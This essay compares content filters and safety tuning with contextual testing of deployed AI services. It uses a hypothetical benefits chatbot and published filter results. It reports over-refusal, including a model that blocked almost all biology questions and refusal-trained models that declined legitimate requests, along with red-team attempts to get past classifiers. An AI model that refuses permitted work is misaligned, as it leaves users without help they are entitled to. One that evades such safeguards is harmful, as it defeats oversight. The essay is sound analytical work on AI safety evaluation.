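# Content filters and contextual testing as responses to sociotechnical harm from AI systems

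## What filters, safety tuning and contextual tests do

Organisations that offer AI systems to the public mostly protect people by filtering what goes into a system and what comes out, and by choosing models trained to refuse or soften dangerous answers. Both methods target words, images or code that could hurt someone or help someone do harm. But an unremarkable answer can also cause harm because of who receives it and which institution that person is dealing with. Researchers call this sociotechnical harm, and they disagree about whether better filters and training can deal with it or whether someone has to test each system where people use it.

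*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and traces such harm to an "interplay of technical system components and societal power dynamics". The harms it lists range from stereotyped portrayals of social groups to damage to society at large. They include allocative harm, in which a system withholds money, housing, work or services from people whom society already disadvantages, for example by wrongly denying them welfare benefits. The list also covers demeaning pictures, which a filter might catch from the picture alone. The argument about filters depends on a narrower group of cases, in which the system, its users, their purpose and the institution together produce a harm that nobody could identify from the output.

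### A benefits chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a city pays a monthly rent supplement to poor households and runs a chatbot that answers questions about it. Households with more than $5,000 in savings do not qualify, but money from an injury settlement does not count toward that limit. A claimant whose yearly renewal is due has $8,000 in the bank, all of it from a settlement after a road accident. She tells the chatbot that she has $8,000 in savings and asks about the supplement. It replies that the savings limit is $5,000. She does not renew, so the benefits office closes her claim on the due date and she loses a payment she was entitled to.

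The chatbot stated the general rule correctly. The claimant left out the settlement because she didn't know it mattered. The office followed its procedure, but the same answer would not have harmed her if that procedure had included a phone call before closing a claim.

Real benefit rules work this way too. SNAP, the American food-aid programme, has a federal asset limit of $3,000, or $4,500 if someone is elderly or disabled, but 37 states and the District of Columbia do not apply a limit to most applicants. Propel, a company that builds technology for benefit claimants, asked 44 models in August and September 2025 whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could be eligible, and reported the results in *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*. The older GPT-3.5 answered that the savings might rule the person out, which would lead most people in most states to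 give up wrongly. GPT-5 and several other newer models named the 13 states that still apply a limit. So part of the problem shrinks as models improve, without any filter or local test. But Propel tested only one question, whose answer is on the public web, whereas the city's claimant needs a chatbot that asks where her savings came from.

Everything in the example apart from the model belongs to the *deployment context*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), follows an international usability standard in defining context as users, goals, tasks and resources, together with the technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational surroundings. In the example, these are the claimants, the chat window and its language, the savings rule with its exception, and the office's habit of closing lapsed claims without a call. The city is the *deployer*, the organisation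 that puts a model to use in a service. The *developer* is the company that built the model, and it may never have seen the savings rule. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, draws on the view from older research that nobody can understand a model's behaviour apart from the institution using it. As part of that research, Selbst and colleagues warned in 2019 that an organisation cannot move a system into a new setting without rebuilding the supports around it.

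### What a filter and safety tuning do with the answer

A *content filter* is a classifier separate from the model. It scores a message, an answer or a whole exchange, and when the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the item, logs it or sends it elsewhere, such as to a member of staff. Any threshold produces both *false positives*, where the filter stops something harmless, and *false negatives*, where it lets something harmful through. False positives are easiest to see in crude filters that match keywords. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a rigid filter for the term "self-harm", which treats a public health campaign the same way as a message from a person in crisis.

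The claimant's question and the reply are both about savings. Neither contains violence, sexual material or encouragement to self-harm, so both score close to zero and pass. Lowering the threshold would not help her, because a filter strict enough to stop this reply would also stop it for every claimant to whom it correctly applies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) rates the filtering of inputs and outputs as "very effective" at reducing accidental harms and misuse. That rating concerns potentially harmful inputs and outputs, and this exchange contains nothing harmful that a general filter could score.

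*Safety tuning* changes the model itself. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. After this training, the model more often refuses some requests, adds warnings, or gives a safer partial answer. A rater who looked at the claimant's exchange would see a polite and accurate reply and would have no reason to mark it down. According to Bengio and colleagues, the method still has no solution for responses that help in one context and do harm in another, or for responses that are hard for a rater to check.

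Tuning might add a caveat, for instance that exceptions exist and that the claimant should ask the office before deciding. If she follows that advice, she keeps her payment. Propel's older models often told people to call their local office, but Propel still judged their answers harmful because a lay reader would mainly conclude that applying was not worth the time. This is Propel's interpretation, as it did not observe claimants acting on the answers. The developer cannot tell from the model whether a caveat works on people who are tired, busy or used to official disclaimers.

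### What a contextual test does with it

*Contextual testing*, or deployment-specific evaluation, means evaluating one deployment with its own users, tasks and consequences. It overlaps with other kinds of testing. In a pilot that NIST reported in November 2025, model testing meant sending a chatbot a fixed set of prompts, *red teaming* meant people trying to make it misbehave, and *field testing* meant ordinary people using it for realistic tasks. In a scenario about television, model testing used questions about the plot and characters of *Friends*, red teamers tried to extract endings that the chatbot was supposed to withhold, and field testers tried to learn about a series without spoilers. Field testing is the fullest form of contextual testing, but fixed prompts and red teaming can also be contextual if testers base them on the service's own rules and cases.

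For the rent supplement, the city might invite real claimants to bring their papers, ask the chatbot about their own situation, and say what they would do next. A caseworker would compare each plan with what the person can actually claim. The woman with the settlement would say she will not renew, and the caseworker would see the fault at once.

A contextual test can show how a system handles an exception only if someone to whom the exception applies takes part. If it applies to one claimant in fifty, a test with 20 randomly chosen claimants has about a one in three chance of including at least one such person, and a test with 150 has about a 95 per cent chance. A city that already knows its exceptions can improve these odds by inviting people to whom they apply.

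A test's result also depends on what the city decides to measure. If testers compare the chatbot's replies with the headline rule on the city's website, the reply about the $5,000 limit passes. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes that, before any testing, evaluators establish what matters to the people who use, run and oversee a system and turn it into something they can observe. For the benefits office, that might be whether claimants leave the conversation knowing what to do. Without this step, the paper argues, evaluators fall back on measures that look rigorous but drift from what they were meant to capture.

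*Context-aware* evaluation takes fewer resources than a field test. A judge rates an answer using a description of the user, whereas in *context-blind* evaluation the judge rates the same answer for an unspecified user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a significant gap between the two ratings, especially for highly vulnerable users. A context-aware judge who knew about the settlement could spot the error in the claimant's exchange. But the judge in that study was a language model, and the gap between its ratings doesn't measure what happened to any user.

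Contextual tests also cover the filters. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, advises testers to reach a system as its users do, with its input and output filters running. The same test that reveals the savings error would also reveal a filter that wrongly stops claimants from describing an injury.

### Acting on a message and learning about a deployment

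These tools differ in kind, so asking which is best is misleading. A filter acts on every message as it passes, without anyone having to make a decision at the time. Tuning happens before release and shifts the model's tendencies in every later conversation. A test produces knowledge about a deployment but changes no conversation, so the claimant is as exposed the day after it as she was the day before. She becomes safer when the city makes the chatbot ask about the source of savings, or when the office starts to ring people before it closes their claims. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes evaluation from mitigation, and calls evaluation "a critical precursor to taking action".

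Fixing a fault can take much longer than finding it, as New York City's chatbot for business owners shows. The city announced the chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, in October 2023. Journalists tested it and published their results on 29 March 2024. According to *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), a follow-up by The Markup, one of the two newsrooms involved, the bot had said that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The law forbids the first two, and the third in all but rare circumstances. Four days after the investigation appeared, Mayor Eric Adams said that the chatbot would stay online while the city fixed it. The city put a more prominent warning on the page against treating replies as legal or professional advice, but when the reporters asked the bot whether they could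 use it for professional business advice, it said yes.

The city acted on the findings in part, improving some answers and, it appears, narrowing the range of questions the bot would take. But it left the chatbot up long after that, taking it down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the journalists published, and largely to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that a member of new mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting and suggested the bot as a possible saving. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars.

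The problem with New York's chatbot was easier to detect than the one in the constructed rent-supplement case. Anyone who knew the law could find the New York chatbot's false answers by asking it questions. The rent-supplement chatbot's answer is true, so a lawyer checking it against the general rule would approve it.

### Three claims and three positions

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that filters are not enough, that contextual tests are necessary, and that filters are unnecessary.

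One serious harm that a well-built filter had no reason to stop is enough to show that filters are insufficient, and there are many candidates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that a model can pass every benchmark and still do severe harm in a school or a companion app. Incident records rarely include messages that a filter blocked, so they provide little evidence of how much harm the safeguards prevented. Still, few dispute that filters are insufficient. Even Bengio and colleagues, who rate them highly, write that effective technical safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, because adoption and implementation vary between developers and settings.

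Contextual tests may still be unnecessary, because the city could instead buy a better model, have a caseworker read every reply about eligibility, or stop the chatbot from answering questions about entitlement. Anyone who wants to require the tests has to show that they find faults that these measures would leave in place, that a city can afford them, and that somebody acts on the results.

Few people think filters are unnecessary. Even Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, accept that training models to refuse is important for content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of who requests them or how they are used. They are discussing training, but the same reasoning applies to filters, because a filter's inability to assess context doesn't matter when the content is harmful in every context.

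The dispute grew out of two traditions, which McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Safety engineers have long assessed a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, while people working on the most advanced AI models typically assess the model apart from any application. In October 2023 Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, called tests of a model's capabilities "critical, but insufficient" and proposed adding tests of human interaction and of wider social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay followed in March 2024, and in May O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the deployment. NIST (2026) invited comments on a draft framework for AI evaluation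 between August and October 2026, and in September it published a manual for planning tests like those in its pilot.

There are three main positions. One is to rely on filters and safety tuning and keep improving them. Another is to test each deployment in the setting where people use it. The third is to keep filters everywhere as a *baseline safeguard*, a minimum that applies whatever else a deployer does, and to add contextual tests. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether the harm is visible in the text that a filter scores, whether anyone can give filters and models the context they lack, and whether general test results hold in a particular service. They also disagree about who bears the burden of wrongly blocked messages, how much contextual tests miss, and which organisation should have to filter and which should have to test.

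## The case for relying on filters and safety tuning

Most people who argue for relying on filters and safety tuning work for the companies that build the models. A large developer has too many customers to study one by one, so it wants protection that works before anyone has looked at a particular use. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released one new model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. By this reasoning, most customers would not have the model at all without the filters.

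### From a written policy to a blocked answer

Developers of recent filters start from a written policy, which some call a constitution, that sets out rules in ordinary language for what to block and what to allow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one that Anthropic wrote for chemical weapons. It restricts help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing dangerous chemicals, but permits lists of common medicines, facts about household products and school chemistry so that the filter doesn't treat all chemistry as dangerous. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a filter that anyone can download. Its policy names legitimate settings such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims, and its developers use these settings to produce harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent.

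The developer then has to turn the policy into training data. A classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. People can label real conversations by hand, but a language model can write far more examples. Sharma and colleagues used a model without safety training to write questions for every category in the policy, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these to produce more examples, and added ordinary questions collected from contractors. When the policy changes, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the filter.

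The trained classifier is usually a smaller language model, and its score is in effect an estimated probability that the text is harmful. When text scores above the threshold, a system can block it, log it, or pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with biology questions sent to Fable 5.

Filters differ in how much text they score. An input filter scores the user's message before the model replies. An output filter scores the reply as the model produces it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful, so that the system can cut the answer off partway through. Either filter can miss harm that is only apparent when the message and reply are read together. For example, "Yes, double the amount" is good advice in reply to a question about pancake batter but may be fatal in reply to one about heart medicine. *Constitutional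 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the message that prompted it.

This classifier needed about 50 per cent more computation than the two filters it replaced, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it. The check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges on to the larger classifier, and the system then decided using a weighted average of the two scores. Because the probe never refuses anything on its own, its designers can make it oversensitive without users noticing.

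### Setting the threshold

Suppose a chemistry filter gives a score of 0.2 to a question about storing pool chlorine, 0.6 to a student's question about how nerve agents affect the body, and 0.55 to a vague request for help purifying a restricted chemical. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both the dangerous request and the student's question, while a threshold of 0.65 allows both. No threshold can block the dangerous request and allow the student's question, because the student's question scores higher. Only retraining the filter, which changes the scores themselves, can reduce both kinds of error.

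For a given classifier, developers usually cap one type of error and minimise the other. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within set limits. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point in refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

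A developer may accept many false positives when a single miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators running a test of long, multi-step tasks reported refusals on about 35 per cent of them.

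In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology policy, spelled out the benign uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now mostly go through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to the weaker model. In the announcement, Anthropic did not give a figure for how often the new classifier misses harmful questions, and said only that it still generally triggers on harmful content and on dual-use research content, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

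The margin can also widen. In its September 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the new model was better at hacking. Even so, the filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though it triggered more often than the one on the less capable Opus 5.

### From refusals to safe completions

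In safety tuning, human raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently prefer "I can't help with that" to instructions for making a bomb, the main model learns to refuse requests for such instructions. Developers now replace some of the human rating with automated judges that apply a written policy.

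*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI moved away from plain refusals. Refusal training turns safety into a yes-or-no judgement about the user's intent, which is often unclear from a prompt. In virology, for instance, policy writers had to choose between a model that refused nearly every question and one that might give dangerous detail to someone who sounded like a student. OpenAI's alternative, built into GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead. The model learns to answer harmless questions in full, give general guidance without operational detail where the policy restricts a subject, and decline with a reason and an alternative where it can't safely help at all. Under the revised policy, a question about how car thieves work gets a broad overview of well-known methods. A user who announces a plan to hurt someone gets a polite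 refusal, even if the information requested is harmless.

The training has two stages. An existing model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy, reasons about the policy and answers. The new model then trains on that reasoning and answer with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score *s* for compliance with the policy and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

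*r* = *h* × *s*

In an invented example, a detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so it earns 0. A bare refusal has *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, so it earns 0.1. An overview that offers useful alternatives has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, so it earns 0.6. The model therefore does best by helping as much as the policy allows.

To measure the new reward's effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and graded both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the other model's, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model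 refused. Human reviewers also compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders put 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. These two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method.

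Other researchers have taken up the same aim. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing when it refuses. Refusals have also become harder to overcome. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests of attempts to obtain forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. A supporter of this position can fairly take this as a sign that safety and usefulness need not conflict.

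### What Anthropic's filters achieved

The most detailed published measurements of filters come from Anthropic's two generations of Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues mainly tested the original design on 5,681 attempts to extract answers to ten questions about chemical weapons that used techniques absent from the filters' training data. The model's safety training alone stopped 14 per cent of these attempts, and adding input and output filters raised this to more than 95 per cent. The filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Wrongful refusals rose more noticeably among people asking about chemistry.

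Anthropic also invited 405 outsiders to attack a filtered model, offering up to $15,000 for a technique that worked across ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this was an early prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. The 3,000-hour and 0.38-point figures describe different systems, and quoting them together makes the filter look tougher and less intrusive than any single version the researchers tested. An improved filter covering the same wider range of weapons as the prototype refused about 1.74 per cent of real traffic, but the outsiders never attacked it directly.

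Cunningham and colleagues compared the older design with three newer ones. They counted a serious breach whenever one technique produced harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
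| Exchange classifier with a cheap first stage | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation required, so little that this is no longer much of a reason to leave a filter out. The company also reports an 87 per cent fall in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent of queries. But when the researchers reset the older design's thresholds for the newer comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the fall probably came from something other than the new architecture.

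The breach rates are based on very few breaches. The final system had one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous design's rate, between one and two would be expected, so this test is too small to establish which of the two is tougher. The three newer designs together provide better evidence of progress, with eight breaches in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. Determined users do sometimes get past filters, and Anthropic concedes that no system on the market has perfect defences.

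### The argument from scale

A supporter can combine these points into an argument that also applies to services unrelated to weapons. A city that builds a benefits chatbot on a commercial model automatically gets the developer's safety tuning, and so does a two-person company or a charity with no technical staff. Few of them could recruit 150 claimants for a test like the one the rent-supplement office might run. If protection depends on each deployer's testing, the deployers with the least money will provide the least protection, and their users may be the people who need it most.

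A filter can also stop a dangerous answer before the user has finished reading it. By contrast, New York's business chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after journalists reported its errors. Fixes made centrally also spread quickly. When Anthropic retrained its biology filter in August 2026, the improvement applied across its products, and no hospital or school had to find the fault, write a new rule or persuade a supplier to act.

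Finally, developers can count a filter's failures. They can set a limit on wrongful refusals, compare each version with the last and publish the results for outsiders to criticise. Findings from contextual tests are harder to compare, since a fault in one city's rent scheme may have no counterpart elsewhere. However, false negatives are harder to count than false positives. Developers can estimate false positives from ordinary traffic by checking the exchanges a filter flagged, but the filter doesn't flag harmful exchanges that scored low, so figures for false negatives come mainly from attacks the developers staged themselves.

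Deployers also do not all get the same protection. An organisation that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines gets the tuning but not the developer's filters, unless it installs a filter such as HaloGuard. Some fixes are made outside the model. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions that its own chat service gives the model. A company that builds a different service on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it would not automatically get that fix.

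### What the scores cover

The main objection to this argument is that its numbers measure only harms already written into a policy. The 95 per cent in Anthropic's main test is a share of attacks built around ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues note that their red-team exercise used a chatbot and preset questions, which leaves open how the filters perform in other settings. In the automated tests by Yuan and colleagues, an answer counted as "safe" if the grader found no breach of the policy for that prompt's category, such as illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate speech or private information. Halving the failures in those categories would be a real gain, but it would give no information about failures outside them.

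The reward formula has the same limit. The reply to the rent-supplement claimant would score 1 for safety and probably score high for helpfulness, so training would reinforce the answer that cost her the payment.

The human reviewers in the OpenAI study worked without the company's policy and still favoured the safe-completion models, so the gains don't depend entirely on OpenAI's definition of safety. But they were judging answers about illicit behaviour, and OpenAI had told them to consider only the risk of enabling harm. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's improvements extend to severe scenarios where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. That result is more relevant to sociotechnical harm, at least where the model has access to the context.

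A developer can also extend the policy quickly because its rules are in ordinary language. For example, Anthropic could add a rule that a chatbot must ask where a claimant's savings came from before mentioning a savings limit. But someone would first have to discover the fault at the benefits office, and a rule about injury settlements that suits one city's rent scheme could be wrong for another's.

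## The case that harm depends on the deployment

Engineers have long known that a part that works well in one place can cause an accident in another. Since the 1950s some of them, at first in American aerospace, have practised system safety, which means looking for danger in how the parts of a system affect one another and the people around them. Writers who want AI systems tested in use borrow heavily from this field, especially from Nancy Leveson of MIT.

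### Safety as a property of the whole system

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) distinguishes safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it meets its specification over time and under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both worked as designed. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced stray signals, as engineers expected. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the crash.

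An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench, but Leveson calls statements about its safety meaningless unless they refer to the plant around it. A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is dangerous only in the mall. In this sense, the rent-supplement chatbot and the benefits office were both reliable, and the claimant lost her payment because of how they interacted.

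Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Whoever keeps a process safe needs a goal, a means of acting, an accurate picture of the process and a way to observe its current state. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* lacked the last of these. He could not see the bow doors from the wheelhouse, no indicator light showed their position, and he assumed that a crew member had closed them. The ship capsized and 193 people died. The benefits office has a similar problem. It wants to pay everyone who qualifies and it can keep a claim open, but it assumes that people who do not renew no longer qualify, and it receives no information that would correct this assumption. A filter on the chat window would not supply that information.

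The method that follows from this starts with hazards. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's definition to AI, in which a hazard is a system state that leads to an accident under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Designers list the states the system should never be in and try to make them impossible. For the rent supplement, one such state is that an eligible household's claim is about to close and nobody has asked why the household did not renew. A phone call before closure removes that hazard, whether the household failed to renew because of a chatbot, a misread leaflet or a lost letter.

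Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this reasoning to current AI. They class alignment training, benchmarks, red teaming and filters as work on components. They accept that good components are necessary, but deny that testing a component can establish that a system is safe. Few people reject this in principle. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, quotes that report's own definition of system safety, which covers organisational structures and human factors as well as hardware and software.

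*From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts Leveson's hazard analysis to AI, points out that engineers have traditionally used the method where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft that could crash. But with AI, people may disagree about whether, for example, a chatbot that discourages doubtful claims is harming claimants or saving public money. The analysis cannot settle that disagreement, so the city has to decide what counts as a loss before anyone can look for hazards.

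### The framing trap and the portability trap

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness reached a similar view. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" for designers who treat fairness as a feature of software, two of which are directly relevant to filters.

A designer falls into the framing trap by defining the system too narrowly. The paper's example is software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Its recommendations might be guaranteed to treat racial groups alike, but a judge decides who is released, and judges follow such recommendations inconsistently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software recommends release for 60 per cent of defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows every recommendation to detain, but also detains 10 per cent of those recommended for release in one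 group and 30 per cent in the other. Then 54 per cent of the first group and 42 per cent of the second are released, even though the software recommended release at the same rate for both.

The portability trap is the mistake of reusing a solution in a social setting it was not built for. Selbst and colleagues warn that this can go wrong even between two courts that do the same job, because local concerns about fairness differ. Kroll and colleagues describe a deadly example of the same mistake in aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The new aircraft's version of the subsystem differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

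Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that a system that avoids the portability trap, by taking enough of its setting into account to be fair there, will no longer transfer easily to other settings. The argument for filters from scale depends on easy transfer, since a developer builds the same filter for all its customers. The trap is a weak objection to filters where the danger is much the same everywhere, as with instructions for making nerve gas. It is a stronger objection to a single rule about savings meant to work for every benefits office.

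### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues turned these ideas into a scheme for testing generative AI in three layers, each covering more of the surrounding context than the last. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the case for testing in context has supporters inside the companies that build models.

*Capability* tests examine the system and its technical parts, including its filters. *Human interaction* tests examine what happens to the people who use it. *Systemic impact* tests examine effects on institutions, the economy or the natural environment. With misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model states falsehoods, an interaction test measures whether readers believe them, and a systemic test might track trust in the news. The rent supplement chatbot passes a capability test of whether it states the savings rule correctly, but fails an interaction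 test of whether claimants with exempt savings realise they can renew. A systemic test would check whether more eligible households lose their payments after the launch.

The three kinds of test can run at the same time, and a result in one may hint at a problem in another. But Weidinger and colleagues found that researchers had mostly tested capability. Of the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, 85.6 per cent tested capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) then systematically searched English-language work up to 15 December 2023. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found that few tested anything beyond the model's output.

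Those counts are three years old. The closest newer count, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), covers 186 reports and seven kinds of social impact. Depending on the kind, between 50 and 92 per cent of the reports contained no evaluation of it. Large gaps therefore remained, but a report can cover a topic such as bias with a capability test alone, so we cannot tell from this count whether the share of interaction tests has grown.

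A test can involve people without testing how they interact with the system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that people in safety studies usually rate a model's outputs and do not use the system themselves. The reviewers who compared OpenAI's refusal-trained and safe-completion models, for example, only rated outputs. Newer work still calls for the wider kind of test. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls capability a poor proxy for effects on people, because models with similar scores can behave differently and lead to different outcomes.

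A shortage of tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. A fixed set of prompts takes little work to write and any laboratory can rerun it, while a study in a hospital may take a year and still counts as one evaluation. The shares describe where researchers put their effort but do not measure how much harm the missing tests would have found.

### The argument from the phishing email

System safety explains why good parts are not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more specific claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, namely that a model often lacks the information it would need to act safely, however well its developer trains it. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The argument has six steps:

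1. A phishing email can read exactly like ordinary office mail, for instance a reminder about an urgent deadline with a link to click. The malice lies in the web page or attachment.
2. The person who asks a model to write the email decides what the model sees, and can leave the page or attachment out.
3. The model may therefore get the same request from a fraudster as from a project manager.
4. It cannot refuse the fraudster without also refusing the manager.
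5. A model that refused to write emails would be of little use to anyone, and would block marketing and much other legitimate work.
6. So the main defence has to sit where the missing facts are visible.

These steps don't depend on a flaw in the model's training. A model that followed its safety rules perfectly would still write the email. The third step is the weakest because it is a claim about how people word their requests, which may be true for only some kinds of misuse.

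Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. Someone could still mislead people with a model that never wrote a falsehood, by having it summarise a real news story accurately and adding misleading context afterwards.

Those who argue that harm depends on the deployment propose email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses as defences against phishing. An email scanner is a filter, but it can inspect the link in the email. Their argument therefore counts only against filters placed where they lack the information needed to identify harm.

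#### Scope, exceptions and recommendations

The essay is mainly about misuse, including misuse without malice, such as a student having a model do homework when the model has no information that the task is homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as bias and accidents. They place overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside its scope and say that studying models makes sense there. New York's business chatbot, which made false statements of law, is an example. The essay is therefore poor support for claims about advice services, although people often cite its title as if it covered everything.

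They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful in itself and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent too, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot verify consent. In the corrected footnote, they say that such images fit the rule, but that refusing all nudes is still a trade-off many developers reasonably make. The copyright exception seems open to the same correction, because a model cannot verify whether the user has a licence.

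The essay makes four recommendations:

- **Put the main defences against misuse outside the model.** They belong at the places where attackers use its output, such as inboxes and social media.
- **Assess marginal risk.** This is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with the internet and existing tools.
- **Use red teaming as early warning.** Since any model can be misused, testers should find out what attackers can newly do, so that others can prepare.
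- **Let outsiders lead it.** A developer has little reason to build the most powerful attack it can, because it might then have to admit to releasing a dangerous product it cannot fix.

None of the four calls for a deployer to test its own service with its own users, so the essay alone is not enough to justify contextual tests.

### What a rule that sees only text can know

A little probability makes the argument more precise. Let *x* be the text a filter sees, and let *c* be the context it does not see, such as who is asking and what they will do with the answer. The chance that a given text leads to harm is then an average over all the contexts in which people send it:

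P(harm | *x*) = Σ P(harm | *x*, *c*) × P(*c* | *x*), summed over all contexts *c*

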